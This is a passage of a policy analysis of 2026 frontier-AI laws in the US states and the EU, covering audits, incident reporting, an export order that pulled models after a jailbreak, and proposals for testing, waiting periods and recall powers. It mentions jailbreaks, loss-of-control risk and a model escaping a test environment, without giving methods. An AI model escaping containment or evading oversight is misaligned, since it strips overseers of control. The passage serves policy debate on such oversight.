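From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines the developer's internal controls and reports any material failure to comply. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

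An annual audit is an improvement because someone outside the company will compare what it claims with what it does. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, not whether a model is safe, so a developer with a vague framework could pass easily. The audit may also come long after a problem, since a model could be trained, used internally and retired between two visits.

#### Power to stop a model

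None of the three states has a process for an agency to approve models or order a dangerous one off the market. New York's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and it would be trivial for the largest developers.

The act forbids large developers to build or run a frontier model in New York without registering. The specific penalty for doing so is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, and registering involves no judgement of the model's safety. An earlier version of the act banned developers from releasing any model they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, but the amended act omits that ban.

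| Law | Main threshold | Deadline for reporting incidents | Internal use | Power over a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | 10²⁵ calculations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Probably covered, but untested | Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ calculations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Summaries, usually every three months | Fines |
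| New York RAISE Act | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same | Fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as New York | Same | Fines, with annual audits from 2028 |

### Federal measures in the United States

The federal government has no comparable law on frontier models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary vetting, in which the government can examine a new model for up to 30 days. That is about the same as the four weeks the European code considers appropriate for most outside evaluations. The government has kept its standards secret. Amodei wanted the order to make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

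On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so the government could do little more than complain if a company broke its promise. It has still had some effect, since OpenAI let in its four outside groups partly to meet a commitment in the accord.

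The one federal measure that took a model off the market relied on export controls. According to Greenberg Traurig, the Commerce Department's order of 12 June against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff because export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export").

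#### Why an export rule is a poor recall

An export rule treats people differently by nationality, although a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it. The June order as written would have let an American criminal keep using Fable but barred a Canadian protecting a hospital in Boston from using it. By contrast, when a carmaker recalls a model with faulty brakes, the recall covers every owner of an affected car.

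The order stopped the American criminal only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality and so shut the models down for everyone. If the company had been able to check, it could have obeyed the order while leaving every US citizen able to exploit the flaw, which would have made the order less effective as a safety measure.

An export rule also burdens customers, who cannot repair the model. A company's software may pass requests to a model automatically, so a foreign employee can use a controlled model without knowing it. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every internal tool, agent and automatic connection that might lead to Fable or Mythos. A safety recall could leave most of this work to the developer, which can block the model on its own servers.

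Finally, the order did not require any specific repair. A recall normally ends when the maker has fixed the defect, but the government lifted these controls in return for general promises about future conduct.

In the government's defence, it had few alternatives, because vetting was voluntary and California could impose only fines. The order also worked within hours, and if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, a clumsy shutdown would have been better than none. The lack of alternatives is a good argument for giving an agency a proper recall power before the next emergency.

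### The invented model under these laws

To see how the triggers work together, suppose the dates for the model in the first section fall in 2028, when all these laws apply. The developer has more than $500 million in revenue, operates in all three states, sells in Europe and has signed the European code. The model takes more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

| Date in 2028 | Event | State laws | European rules |
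|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March | Training | Developer is already registered in New York and has published its framework | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10²⁵ |
| 15 March | Employees start using the model | Risk review if the use is "extensive"; later a confidential summary | Perhaps a Model Report, if employees use it in the EU |
| 1 May | Partners start | Transparency report due | Model Report due if a partner is in the EU |
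| 20 May | A partner finds a jailbreak | No incident report unless the definition is met | No incident report unless serious harm follows |
| 20 June | Developer's own review | No new duty | No new duty |
| 1 July | General release | New report if the model has changed substantially since May | Updated report if its capabilities have changed materially |
| 1 September | Update | Same test | Same test |
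| 1 November | Withdrawal from the public | Internal-use summaries continue | Incident reports continue |

The most important legal date is 1 May, when the first partners get access. By then, the developer must have published a summary of its risk assessments, but its own review is still 50 days away. It would have to hold the review earlier or publish a report with little in it. The state laws also require its framework to explain how it reviews risks before deciding to deploy. These laws would close the 50-day gap if companies followed them in good faith.

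They do much less about the 47 days before partners get access. Whether the developer must review the risks on 15 March, when employees start using the model, depends on what "extensively" means. If the developer files its summaries at the start of each quarter, the New York agency might learn about the model on 1 April, 17 days later, or only on 1 July if the assessment was not ready. In either case, the agency would have no power to stop the use.

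The jailbreak of 20 May does not trigger an incident report because it has not yet hurt anyone. What regulators can require for the September update depends on whether the developer considers it substantial, so the version gap remains largely unchanged.

If the same dates had fallen in 2026, the protection would have been even weaker, because the New York and Illinois laws would not yet have been in force and the Commission could not have enforced its rules until a month after the model's release.

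### Proposals for stronger powers

Most of these laws require developers to describe their precautions. The main 2026 proposals would let someone other than the developer judge whether those precautions are good enough.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which need technical approval before they carry passengers. He proposed mandatory tests by a qualified third party for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or reverse a release. The testers could be a public agency or private bodies that the government licenses and inspects. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposal from the same time, adds fines linked to global revenue that rise with repeated violations. The proposal would cover models above 10²⁵ calculations from companies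 with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. The spending threshold would cover the hypothetical company with $5 billion and no sales.

The June proposal focused on release, and in November Amodei added the earlier stages. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he wants mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, evaluators inside the companies, and safety thresholds that developers must meet before going further. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days before a new model may help develop its successor. Amodei would make this wait a legal requirement and lengthen it to 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait further, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

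If training of the invented model ended on 15 March, a 60-day wait would last until 14 May and a 90-day wait until 13 June. Even the longer wait would end a week before the developer's review. A waiting period is useful only if the law also requires someone to examine the model during the wait and allows an agency to extend it if the results are bad. The wait would also not cover other internal uses, so employees could still connect the model to the company's payroll or customer records on the first day.

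Kwon and Casper discuss other ways to regulate internal use without settling on one. A law could apply once a model does work the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria follow the risk closely, but a regulator would have to trust the company's description of how it uses the model. Alternatively, a law could apply once the total computing power used to run a model passes a set limit. This is easier to verify but less precise, since one agent with access to a sensitive system can do more harm than a model that summarizes a million meetings. Using both would make sense, because the computing limit would still cover companies that understate the risk of their use.

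Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. To enforce a ban, an agency would also need to know which models companies run internally, since it could not otherwise tell whether any of them were illegal.

#### Regulatory capture and political abuse

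Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan has a single point of failure, the regulator. He argues that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also warns that if rules are made for laboratories that can afford large legal teams, established companies would be able to write those rules and keep competitors out.

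The fear that these requirements would hurt smaller competitors is only partly convincing. The proposed thresholds exempt small companies, so at first the costs fall on established ones. But a growing rival would have to meet all the requirements as soon as it crossed the threshold, with less money and experience than Anthropic or OpenAI. It could also struggle to book private testers if the largest developers had already taken most of their time.

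The concern about officials is stronger, and events in 2026 support it. In June Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and wanted to limit the blocking power to his four risks. Within days the government suspended Anthropic's models under a power with no such limits, and a former Trump adviser could not tell whether the motive was political. A law that required published standards, written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal would constrain officials much more than the present arrangement, though an administration could still appoint a loyal regulator.

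#### Secrecy

Regulators need details that companies have good reasons to protect, such as training methods and weaknesses in safeguards. A leak could help competitors and attackers. Kwon and Casper point out that officials in banking, nuclear power and drug regulation can verify confidential information without publishing it, but this requires secure facilities and trained staff.

Confidentiality also makes it harder for the public to judge the regulator. If an agency keeps both its evidence and its standard secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it approved a model after careful review or as a favour. The agency could publish the pass mark, the version tested and the result while keeping the test questions and the flaws found secret.

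thezvi worries less about secrecy than about whether the requirements have any teeth. He welcomes audited risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify a report that a determined company could not manipulate. His objection applies mainly to duties to write documents. It is harder to manipulate an examination that someone else designs and runs, especially if failure blocks the model.

#### Delay

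Amodei says the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. By the rough calculation earlier, a 60 to 90 day wait sets a developer back by no more than 30 to 45 days. For a developer that trains two frontier models a year, these delays would add up to as much as four to six months over two years. That could erase a six-month lead if Chinese developers did not slow down at all. Amodei would offset the delay by restraining China in other ways, and he supports three bills for that purpose.

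A legally required wait would at least apply equally to American competitors. Anthropic's delay of its next model does not bind Google, which released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A voluntary delay puts a company at a disadvantage to competitors that don't delay, so companies that want to slow down have good reason to want a law.

Legislation is also slow. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, and the technology may change completely in that time. Numbers fixed in law, such as 10²⁶ calculations or 60 days, could soon be out of date. An agency could adjust them faster than Congress, but this would give more discretion to the officials Le Pogam distrusts.

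States can act sooner, but Congress might override them. According to Lotz, Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also opposes exempting companies from liability for harm merely because they complied with a safety law. thezvi agrees with both points. Liability is particularly important if the tests are poor, because it gives a company that knows its model is dangerous a reason to hold it back even after the model passes.

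#### State capacity

Blocking a model requires more expertise than receiving reports about it. California and Illinois have assigned the reports to their emergency management agencies, and New York has assigned them to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. New York will charge large developers for the office's costs, so its funding will not depend on the state budget. But the office must recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they oversee.

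Amodei acknowledges an old argument against regulation: officials often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. Private testers licensed by the government could supply some of the expertise, but they would need protection from commercial pressure. Illinois's rules on auditors' fees are a useful model for this. Using government testers would not guarantee competence either. The UK institute, one of the most experienced, let models attack real organisations from its own test environment.

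A new agency could start with duties that need little judgement. It could keep a register of models above the threshold, including internal ones, and receive a report whenever a model escapes from a test environment, whether or not anyone dies. It could take on the power to order short suspensions once it had staff able to repeat a developer's tests. Whether to permit the training of a model is the hardest decision to hand over, because the agency would have to judge a system that does not exist yet, using evidence that developers are only beginning to learn how to produce.
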